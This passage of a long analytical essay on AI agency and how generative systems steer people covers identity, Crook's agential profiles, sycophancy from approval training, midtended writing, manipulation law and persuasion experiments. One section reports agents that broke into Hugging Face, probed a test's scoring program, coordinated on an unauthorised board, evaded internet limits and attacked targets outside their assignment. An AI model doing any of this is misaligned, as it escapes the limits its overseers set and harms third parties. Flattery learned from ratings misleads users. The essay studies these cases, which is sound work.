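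Perrier and Bennett answer the objection that people are inconsistent too by arguing that a person persists however anyone describes her, while an AI agent's identity can change with its description. They also mention companies, whose stability comes from reliable legal practices, but this example partly supports the opposing view. If laws and records can keep a company stable, a fixed harness and a well-kept log might do the same for an AI agent, at least for the length of a project. The agent could still depart from its log, just as employees sometimes depart from company policy.

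Perrier and Bennett's argument works better against lasting goals than against short-term ones, because an agent can pursue something all afternoon without an identity that survives until next month. It does need a lasting identity to have a will, if that means holding to ends it has set for itself. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring how stable a system's identity and goals are before and during its use, rather than giving up such agents. They suspect that developers can't remove the instability without losing some of the models' versatility.

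### Agents that went beyond what they were allowed to do

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

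At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI then stopped the run. The same month, The Next Web reported that in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

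All of these are departures from instructions. They also make it hard to argue that the weaknesses Perrier and Bennett list stop AI agents from carrying out long, complicated projects. But an agent can exceed its permissions without having a goal of its own. A courier who drives across someone's lawn to deliver a parcel by noon is still pursuing her employer's goal, though by means her employer would forbid.

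METR's report suggests something similar about the Hugging Face attack. METR judged that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scoring program worked, and less by stealing the answers. Nobody had told them to investigate the scoring, but knowing how a test awards points helps in getting a high score, and developers commonly reward high scores in training. The agents' interest in the scoring program could therefore be a sub-goal of the task, or a more general tendency that training had produced by accident, like the CoinRun program's tendency to run to the end of the level.

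Researchers could apply the counterfactual test by repeating the exercise in a sealed simulation and giving the agents a full description of the scoring at the start. If the agents then left other systems alone, their original attack was probably an attempt to learn about the scoring. Researchers could also guarantee full marks in advance. If the agents still investigated the scoring program, they would seem to be pursuing something other than the score.

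What the agents took to be true also matters. In Anthropic's badly configured tests, a model may have treated a real company's computers as part of the exercise. If it did, it didn't intend to break into a real company, just as Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle. The harm is the same either way, but the remedy differs. A model that mistakes a real target for part of a test needs better information about its surroundings. If it recognizes that the target is real and carries on, it needs different training or tighter limits.

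Investigators ascribe a motive to a system to explain why it did one thing and not another. Such a motive can be real, and knowing it helps to predict what the system will do next. But we also ascribe motives to a dog that digs up a flower bed, without supposing that the dog chose its ends or could reconsider them. To show that the agents had a will, investigators would need evidence that the agents kept to the same end in later sessions, when there was no score to gain and the prompt no longer favoured it, and that they could weigh that end against others and give it up.

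## How can a system without a will steer what people decide?

The resident who read that the council would close the library stayed home on the night of the vote, although nobody had wanted her to. Philosophers and sociologists were arguing about this kind of influence long before generative AI, mostly using guns, bridges and speed bumps as examples.

### Guns and speed bumps

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour compares two slogans. Gun control campaigners say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. In the second view, a gun is a neutral tool that makes killing more efficient but adds nothing to its owner's intentions.

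Latour thinks both slogans are wrong to treat the person and the gun as fixed before the person picks it up. Suppose an angry man wants to hurt someone, isn't strong enough, and picks up a gun. He may return to his original goal, and then the gun was only a tool. But holding the gun may also give him a new goal, so that he wants to kill when he had only wanted to injure. Latour calls this change of goals "translation". It is what he means by "interference", the first of four senses in which he thinks technology mediates action.

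His speed bump is a calmer example. According to FutureLearn, an online course provider, the bump changes the driver's goal from protecting other people to protecting the car's suspension. She still slows down, as the town wanted. *The Lives of Bots* (2018) compares speed bumps with the small programs that enforce rules on Wikipedia. A speed bump seems to do roughly the same job as a police officer, but the job changes when a thing does it, partly because nobody can argue with a speed bump.

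The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds a similar view. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* quotes him as writing that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman, so that agency belongs to the person and the gun together. Miller is sympathetic but worries that this relies too much on how carrying a gun feels. He carried a rifle for about three years of military service, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. So an artefact can make some behaviour more likely without affecting every user the same way.

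The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, takes the opposing view and denies that artefacts contain values. As Miller reconstructs the argument, an artefact could contain values in an interesting sense only if we could find them by examining it, and we can't. Pitt's example is the bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to a well-known story, which some historians dispute, the planner Robert Moses had them built low so that buses couldn't pass under them, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on buses away from the beaches. Pitt asks anyone who believes this to show where the racism is on the blueprint, which gives the height only as a number.

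*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) replies that the question is whether a bridge's design gives us good reason to expect certain effects when people use it, since nobody thinks values are literally inside the bridge. Miller mentions city benches with high bars between the seats. The bars stop homeless people from sleeping there, and they work partly because other people hardly notice them.

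Pitt is right that a bench wants nothing and that only a person can explain why the bars are there. Latour and Verbeek are also right that we can't predict what people will do just from what they wanted beforehand, since the things around them can change what they want. These claims are compatible because, even if only people have purposes, things can affect which purposes they have.

Generative models complicate Pitt's side of the argument. An engineer who designs a speed bump knows what it will do to drivers. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an AI system that uses traffic data to design a new arrangement of road signs for a whole city. The signs and the system have only derived intentionality, but the system can keep producing new signs without anyone deciding what each one should make drivers do. Similarly, the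 people who built a model that summarises articles did not choose the word "will".

### Crook's agential profiles

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook argues that such systems are risky because they fit neither of our usual categories, tool and agent. He describes a system by its "agential profile", the degree to which it has each of eight properties. His main example is a video recommender trained to maximise the time people spend watching.

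| Dimension | Meaning | The recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without outside prompting | Low to moderate |
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about certain results in varied conditions | High |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on one's preferences, goals and reasons | Very low |
| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High |
| Embodiment | Having a physical body in an environment | Very low |
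| Flexibility | Adjusting behaviour to the context | Moderate to high |
| Learning | Changing behaviour as a result of experience | Fairly high |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |

The recommender picks from an enormous set of videos, adapts to each viewer and can plan a sequence of recommendations. But it does nothing until someone opens the app, and it can't evaluate whether watch time is worth pursuing. Crook says that no other kind of thing has exactly this combination of traits. A bacterium, for example, has a body and keeps itself alive, while an industrial robot has a body but adapts far less.

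#### Recognising an agent and dealing with one

A runner who meets a growling stray dog will probably slow down or take another path. She recognises the dog as an agent without having to think about it. According to the research that Crook cites, people recognise something as an agent mainly because it has a body, moves on its own, visibly pursues a goal, and persists over time.

Other properties make an agent hard to "negotiate", Crook's term for achieving one's own goals while dealing with it. People are hard to negotiate partly because they learn quickly, adapt, and pursue their goals effectively, none of which an observer can see at a glance. In animals and people, these properties usually occur alongside the ones that make an agent easy to recognise, so the sight of an agent works as a warning. The recommender gives little such warning because it has few of the recognisable properties,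 though it has many of those that make an agent hard to negotiate.

The recommender scores highly on goal-directedness, which is on both of Crook's lists, but viewers are unlikely to notice because they don't see the goal being pursued. A viewer sees only a row of thumbnails, and the pattern that would reveal the goal is spread over thousands of recommendations to other people.

#### When a system works against its user

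Two chess players are adversaries because one can win only if the other loses. Crook's definition is meant to cover partial conflicts too, and it relies on the idea of a higher-order goal, which a person has chosen on reflection and uses to judge her own conduct, such as staying healthy or qualifying for a profession. Without some such idea, we would have to say that people prefer whatever they freely do and can never act against their own interests.

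On Crook's definition, system A is adversarial towards person B if A behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on B acting against her higher-order goals. "As if" means that A needs no intention to harm B and no knowledge of what her goals are. To a first approximation, her act x runs against her goal y when

P(y | x) < P(y | x′)

where x′ is a reasonable alternative to x. In words, she is less likely to achieve y if she does x than if she does x′.

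In an invented example, a student who wants to become a nurse has an exam in the morning. If she watches videos for another 130 minutes (x), her chance of passing is 0.55. If she stops after 10 minutes (x′), it is 0.80. So watching longer makes her less likely to reach her goal. These figures have to describe the same student on the same night. Comparing students who watch late with those who don't could mislead, because worried students might both watch more and do worse on the exam.

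Now suppose the recommender can either start the next episode automatically or stop and display the time.

| | Next episode starts | Time appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that she keeps watching | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Expected further watch time | 94 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Chance that she passes | 0.625 | 0.725 |

If the system starts the next episode automatically, the expected watch time is 0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 10, and the student's chance of passing her exam is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.80. A system tuned to watch time starts the episode, which lowers her chance of passing by ten percentage points. It has no information about the exam and would do the same if her result were already certain, so by the test from Ward and colleagues, it doesn't intend to lower her chance.

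The words "depends on" raise a difficulty. If the same student had a free evening and a film she had long wanted to see, the recommender would score the same 130 minutes without conflicting with her goals. The measure depends on her watching, which only sometimes conflicts with what she wants from her life. Crook seems to accept this looser reading, since he says the recommender meets his condition given that excessive use is contrary to users' goals. The same recommender can therefore be adversarial towards a person on Thursday and not on Saturday.

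#### Does recognition make a difference?

Crook sets four conditions for saying that a system's profile helps to explain a harm. The person must suffer harm by acting against her higher-order goals, and the system must be adversarial in the sense just given. The harm must also depend on the system's agent-like abilities, so that a cruder system would have done less damage. Finally, the harm must depend on the person's failure to recognise the system as an agent.

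He argues that compulsive use of video and social media platforms plausibly meets all four conditions. For the third, he cites studies that link recommender systems and personalisation to excessive use. He calls the fourth the most contentious. His evidence for it is that people respond differently to a system when researchers describe it differently, which he accepts is only suggestive.

The fourth condition looks doubtful in some cases. Many people know that a video app is trying to keep them watching, and say so while they watch, just as gamblers know that a casino is run to make money from them. Crook could answer that he means automatic recognition, the kind the runner has when she sees the dog, and that knowing a fact about an app doesn't produce the same alertness. If so, requiring companies to notify people that a system is partly an agent, as he suggests, may not help much unless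 the notice also makes people alert.

Because chatbots hold conversations and call themselves "I", people may see too much agency in them, or the wrong kind, and treat a product as a friend. Crook regards overestimating and underestimating a system's agency as two forms of the same mistake. He thinks neither "tool" nor "agent" gives people sound intuitions about current AI systems.

#### A writing assistant

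Suppose a resident wants to tell the council, in her own words, why the library matters to her. She could ask a writing assistant for a letter and send it with small changes (x), or write a rough version herself and then ask for comments (x′). If her chance of producing a letter that expresses what she thinks is 0.5 with x and 0.7 with x′, accepting the assistant's draft runs against her goal, just as watching ran against the student's.

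But the assistant may still not be adversarial. Suppose its developers trained it on raters' scores for single answers, and its draft would score 8 out of 10. That score doesn't depend on whether she sends the draft unchanged or deletes it and writes her own, so the assistant doesn't meet Crook's definition, even though it has made her less likely to get what she wanted.

The conclusion would change if the company tuned the assistant to maximise the share of its suggestions that users accept. Her sending the draft unchanged would then raise the score, and the case would resemble the recommender. To tell whether a product is adversarial, we therefore need to know what its developers rewarded, because we can't tell from its output. We also need to look at how the steering works, since a system can steer people without being adversarial.

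### How generative models steer

#### Training on approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Training on human ratings can produce this tendency without anyone wanting it.

Raters can easily tell whether an answer is pleasant, but they often can't check whether it is correct. Suppose 60% of them prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. A model that learns to predict their choices using the preference formula given earlier will then score the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

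The developers next adjust the chatbot to get high scores. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, and the strength of this penalty is a number β. If training found the best possible balance, it would multiply the odds of a flattering answer by

exp(0.41/β)

With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 58. A model that used to flatter in one draft out of five would now do so in about fourteen out of fifteen. These numbers only illustrate how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model, since real training doesn't reach this ideal balance and raters also reward accuracy where they can judge it.

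The model also learns which clues in a prompt predict what a person would like to hear. It is more likely to praise the resident's letter if she writes that she thinks it is strong, and to criticize it if she calls it weak. Either way, she becomes more confident in what she already believed but learns little about the letter.

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, describe sycophancy as well documented, but they worry more about companion chatbots that companies optimise for engagement. Such a chatbot could keep trying new ways to hold a person's attention, and might arouse desires she would not otherwise have developed. Public relations firms have attempted this for decades, but they needed staff to study each audience and write the material, whereas a chatbot can do both for one person at a time. Such a companion would fit Crook's definition much more easily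 than the writing assistant does.

#### First drafts and defaults

The first figure or proposal people see pulls their later judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call "anchoring". A first draft can anchor a writer in a similar way.

A resident asks a generative AI system for a letter against the closure of her library. She doesn't mention that she cares about the library mainly because her elderly neighbour spends winter afternoons there to keep warm. The system writes that libraries help children learn to read, a common argument in such letters. She corrects a street name, softens one sentence and sends it. She checked the letter sentence by sentence, and each sentence was fine. Changing its subject would have meant discarding a finished page and starting again, which seemed a lot of work when the letter was already good.

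Defaults work in much the same way. When a system fills in an option, people tend to leave it alone if they lack a strong view or the time to change it. With a generative model, the defaults include the topic, the tone and the order of the arguments as well as the settings.

Schiller and colleagues observe that these systems tend towards average output that rarely reflects the situation of the person who asked for it. If fifty residents use the same assistant, the council may receive fifty letters about children's reading and conclude that the town cares about this. The residents may come to think so too. Schiller and colleagues cite research showing that behaviour can form preferences as well as result from them, so someone who has defended an argument in public may end up believing it.

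#### What a summary leaves out

A summary can mislead people even if everything in it is true. Suppose the library article contains twelve facts and the home page has room for three. There are 220 ways to choose the three, and each could yield an accurate summary.

One summary of a proposal to close a town's only library might include the date of the vote, the expected savings and the falling number of visitors, so that the closure seems a sensible economy. Another might include the date, the protest outside the town hall and the residents' right to speak at the meeting, so that the reader learns she can still do something about it. Wording can also change the reader's impression, since "The council could save £200,000" and "The town could lose its only library" can both be true of the same proposal.

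An editor also selects and frames, but she can usually say what she meant to emphasize. The model's choice depends on what summaries in its training text usually included, what raters liked and what the prompt requested. If newspapers have usually led with costs, the model will too, even though no one decided that costs matter most. Checking each sentence against the article won't reveal the problem, because each sentence is correct. An editor would have to ask what a reader needs to know and then check whether the summary includes it.

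### Intentions that are still forming

Crook compares what a person does with a goal she already has. Someone who faces a blank page may not have one yet.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, point out that writing often drives a writer's intentions, even when she works alone with pen and paper. They describe two loops. In one, the words she puts down lead her to the next ones. In the other, she rereads the text and decides whether it is what she meant. The writer used to carry out both loops herself, and the paper only supported them. Software that completes her sentences can now take part in both. It offers words while she is still working out what to say, and she may feel that a sentence is hers although she didn't write it.

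They call this "midtended" agency because it falls between intended action, which comes from within the person, and extended action, in which she relies on something passive, such as a notebook that stores an address. In Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's more exact definition, midtention occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of a person's intentional production of something, and she keeps some sense of being its author.

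Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo open with the example of a conference speaker who can't find the right word for the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze's prose. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker gratefully adopts it. The suggestion seems harmless here because she already held the opinion and lacked only the word. They also list other reasons for adopting a suggestion, including familiarity, trust, laziness and fear that one's own standards are lower than the system's. A speaker who accepts a word for one of these reasons may be taking on an opinion she didn't have. She may find it hard to tell the two cases apart, since the word seems right in both.

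Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe such systems along two dimensions. "Width" is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read and written. "Depth" is how finely the person's and the system's contributions interlock, from whole texts through sentences to single words and letters. A writer who receives a whole draft can judge it at her own pace, but one who receives a suggestion every few words has to make many small decisions quickly. The more the system knows of her style, the more each suggestion will look like something she would have written. Making an assistant more convenient can therefore also make its influence harder to notice.

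#### Losing the answer to "why?"

Anscombe holds that a person who acts intentionally can say why without observing herself. Zhang and Varshney describe a sketcher who couldn't explain the shading that an AI tool had produced. They add that people often act together without each of them knowing the full reason. A sailor who hauls a rope in a storm may not know why the ship is turning, but he can refer the question to the captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney argue that someone who uses an AI system has nobody to refer the question to, because the system doesn't share her purpose and can't give or receive reasons.

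This loss is harder to notice in midtended writing than in the sketch. If a councillor asks the resident why she wrote about children's reading, she won't have to say that the AI chose the topic. She can repeat the letter's argument for why reading matters, even though that argument isn't what led her to write about it.

Writers without AI also discover their reasons late and sometimes make them up afterwards, so the difference is partly one of degree. She can also reverse the loss: if she thinks the argument over and keeps it because she decides it is better than her own, she can answer the councillor truthfully.

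#### Doing what people want by changing what they want

An AI system can steer people's decisions even when it follows their instructions. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) criticise the common idea that an AI system is safe if it does what people intend. Using a system helps to form people's intentions. A system rewarded for satisfying those intentions can therefore succeed either by giving people what they already want or by leading them to want something it can easily provide.

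Suppose an assistant satisfies users 95% of the time when they ask for a standard letter and 60% of the time when they ask for a personal one. If users request each kind equally often, it satisfies them 77.5% of the time. If it influences users so that 90% of their requests are for standard letters, that rate rises to 91.5%, even though its writing hasn't improved.

Mitelut and colleagues expect systems to converge on such strategies even if they never seek power. That prediction is too strong if it covers every current model. When a model is trained on separate answers, its reward doesn't depend on whether a user asks for something easier next week. The prediction is more plausible for a system trained on long relationships with the same users, because changes in what they ask for then affect its reward.

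### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

People often call this kind of steering manipulation, which normally suggests that somebody has a plan. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who have written about manipulation online, understand it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. This fits the student's evening fairly well, since she doesn't see how the recommender works and it exploits her tiredness. It is less clear that anyone is hiding anything from her. The company may be, but the recommender's workings are simply out of viewers' sight.

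The philosopher Michael Klenk puts less weight on secrecy and argues that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether the method used gives the other person good reasons. A salesman who openly flatters his customers can be manipulative in this sense. This account is easier to apply to a machine than one based on secrecy. If developers train a system to win approval, and nothing in its training distinguishes approval won by good reasons from approval won by flattery, then its influence is careless in Klenk's sense, whether or not the system has a mind.

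Jessica Pepp and her co-authors have examined the question for machines. One answer is to keep the word "manipulate" for people and say that they manipulate by means of machines. That fits a company that deliberately tunes a companion chatbot to keep lonely customers talking, but not sycophancy that developers never wanted and are trying to remove, because then nobody has the aim that manipulation is supposed to require. Another answer is to call the influence manipulative because of how it works and leave blame for later. Users can then complain about what is happening to them without first proving what someone else intended.

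The European Union's AI Act partly adopts the second answer. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

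Because of the words "or the effect", a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone wanted the distortion, and according to the Act's preamble, the company needn't have intended the harm. But the Act's description of the techniques still includes the word "purposefully". If a chatbot learned flattery in training despite the company's efforts to prevent it, a lawyer could argue that the technique had no purpose behind it. A regulator could answer that "purposefully" describes a kind of technique, regardless of who or what uses it.

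The false library summary would almost certainly fall outside Article 5, because it was an error, not a manipulative technique, and the harm was small. A chatbot that flattered someone into giving up necessary medicine could cause harm on the scale the Act covers, but the dispute about "purposefully" would remain. Most of the steering described here is too mild to be prohibited, but it could still be wrong.

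### When influence becomes interference

One might object that all advice influences people, and that the word "interference" would be useless if it covered every influence. Teachers, friends and maps change what we decide, often without our noticing, and we are usually glad of it.

Two conditions together seem to separate the cases. The first is that the influence doesn't depend on what would make the decision a good one. The second is that the person would reject the influence if she understood how it worked, judging by the goals she had before it began.

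An accurate newspaper influences readers who trust it, but that influence depends on the facts. If the council had already decided, the reporter would have written "will". The "will" in the summary came from a random draw and would have misled the resident no matter how open the question was. She would have ignored the word if she had known this, so it interfered with her decision. Flattery doesn't depend on the facts either, because the resident would have received the same praise for a worse letter.

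A speed bump meets only the first condition, because it slows ambulances along with everyone else, but most drivers would accept it on reflection, at least on their own street. A map program that reroutes a driver around a traffic jam meets neither condition. The recommender meets both, even if the student enjoyed every minute of watching. It started the next episode without regard to her exam, and she would have switched the feature off if someone had asked her that morning.

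The draft letter steers a resident if she had something of her own to say and lost sight of it because she saw a finished page first. She has no complaint if she wanted any decent letter and knew she would get a typical one.

The second condition is weaker because a system used every day may gradually change the goals by which its user would judge it. Frankfurt's test has the same problem when a woman approves of her own silence because she was raised to. Going back to a person's goals from before the influence began helps only if there is some record of them. Before opening the assistant, the resident could write down the one thing she wants the council to know. If the finished letter is about something else, she can ask whether the draft gave her a better argument or just gave her one before she had worked out her own.

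## How much do generative models change what people think, write and choose?

The student who watched videos before her exam and the resident who wrote about children's reading are invented, as are the numbers in their stories, but researchers have measured such effects on real people. In most of their experiments, they randomly assign some participants to use a generative model and compare them with a group that does not use it in the same way. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group did, which might be writing alone, reading a list of arguments, talking with a person or using a model with different instructions.

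### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on a mock discussion page about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For 508 of them, the researchers instructed the model in a hidden prompt to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other 491, to argue the opposite.

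Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good if their assistant favoured it, or bad if their assistant criticised it. Laziness explains only part of this effect. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The slant affected people who finished quickly more strongly, but it also appeared in posts that took four to six minutes.

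Afterwards, the participants answered a survey about their own views. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Psychologists often express such a difference as

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. Here d was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If answers followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random user of the favourable assistant rated social media higher than a random member of the control group about 56% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

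The effect size (d) for the opinions in the posts was about 0.5. The comparison with the survey is rough because the survey used a different scale, but the assistant seems to have changed what people wrote more than what they thought. Some of them probably posted sentences they didn't fully believe. This is close to departure from instructions, because they had set out to give their own view and the assistant moved the text away from it. The change in their survey answers is a case of shaping intentions, in the broad sense that includes beliefs.

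Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already shared the assistant's opinion, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions were unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might have committed participants to it. They asked at the end what each person had thought before the task. Even these recollections leaned slightly towards the assistant's side, so some people may have forgotten their earlier opinion within minutes.

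The researchers wanted to test what a strong slant could do, but at first the model went along with writers who argued firmly for the other side. They therefore had the software insert a second hidden instruction as a reminder just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such reminder, so it may push people less consistently in one direction. The experiment shows what a slanted assistant can do, but not how slanted the usual products are.

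#### Warnings that didn't help

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four co-authors published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing without help.

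People who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information can't be the whole explanation, although people may have read the list less attentively. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words, but this is a little harder to interpret because those people chose to ignore the suggestions and may have differed from the control group to begin with.

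In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so they didn't have to rely on participants' memory of their earlier views. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions didn't shift.

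Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped".

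This weakens the case for Crook's suggestion that companies should notify people when a system is partly an agent, because a notice may not make anyone more careful. Naaman himself writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his.

The experiments don't establish why the suggestions work. Williams-Ceci proposes that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, that they may infer their opinions from it, or that the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily when the survey begins. A person could resist this last effect by deliberately thinking of arguments for the other side, but that might help less if she has already taken her own essay as evidence of what she believes.

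Machines can also shape people's judgements openly, by showing them an answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment with an algorithm that classified faces and did not generate text. Participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. They kept their answer in most trials where the algorithm's differed, but switched in about 33% of them, compared with 0.3% of trials where the answers matched.

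### Persuasion on purpose

Researchers chose the slant in all the writing experiments, but the assistant appeared to be there only to help, and a real product could acquire a slant by accident. By contrast, an AI system told to win an argument is following its operator's instructions when it shapes what people believe.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and skilled people are, building on two large studies from 2025. Hackenburg and other co-authors reported in *Science* that the best strategy for changing political attitudes was to have the model provide a lot of information. Lin and co-authors reported in *Nature* that conversations with an AI could shift voters' preferences.

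The 2026 project consisted of four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a text conversation lasting about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuading models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

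| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people, compared with the control chat | Further points by which AI moved people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(For the coached debaters, the last column uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment.)

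The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, with £1,000 for the best of them. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching raised their effect by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words on average, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Since they changed both at once, the experiment doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more.

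Hackenburg and colleagues think the main reason is the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. But these are group averages, and nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else fixed.

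False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones, which is more worrying. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. One condition for calling influence interference was that it doesn't depend on what would make the decision a good one. Persuasion that works equally well with true and false claims seems to meet that condition, even in a conversation where every claim is true. The experiments didn't cover the separate question of whether participants would reject the influence if they learned this.

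#### Giving away money

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Each first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or with an AI about something unrelated.

Talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and talking with the persuading AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI was therefore roughly three times as effective, although the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, and their skills might count for more in person. We can't infer much about how someone would decide on a monthly payment from what they give out of a £1 bonus.

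The persuaders in all four experiments were strangers to the people they talked with. A friend or a family doctor might do better than the debaters or the AI, because people already have reasons to trust them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 models side with the user. The models judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer was at fault in every case, but the models found the writer not at fault in 51% of cases on average. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figure may not describe current ones.

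Two experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a response, based on GPT-4o's answers, that told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. On a seven-point scale, those told they were in the right rated themselves about two points more in the right than the others did, and were about one and a half points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

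The other 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The supportive version made people rate themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. The effects were smaller than in the imagined cases, perhaps because people know far more about their own conflicts and have already formed an opinion about them.

The experiment shows that the model's stance matters, but it doesn't measure how much worse off people are than they would have been without AI. The researchers instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and no group thought about the conflict alone. A one-point gap could therefore mean that flattery raised people's confidence by a point, that criticism lowered it by a point, or some mixture of the two.

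The live experiment also had no independent verdict on who had behaved badly. Some participants may have been right, in which case it was reasonable for them not to apologise. The researchers measured what people said they were willing to do, and didn't check who made amends later.

Still, this shapes people quite directly, since the study measured repair by asking people about their intentions. A user who asks for an honest opinion and gets flattery also hasn't received what she asked for. She may not notice, since participants described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trains a model on its users' approval will therefore tend to reward flattery.

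### Handing over judgement in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose what participants discuss. To learn how people use a chatbot in ordinary life, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Some of the team worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly examining its own product.

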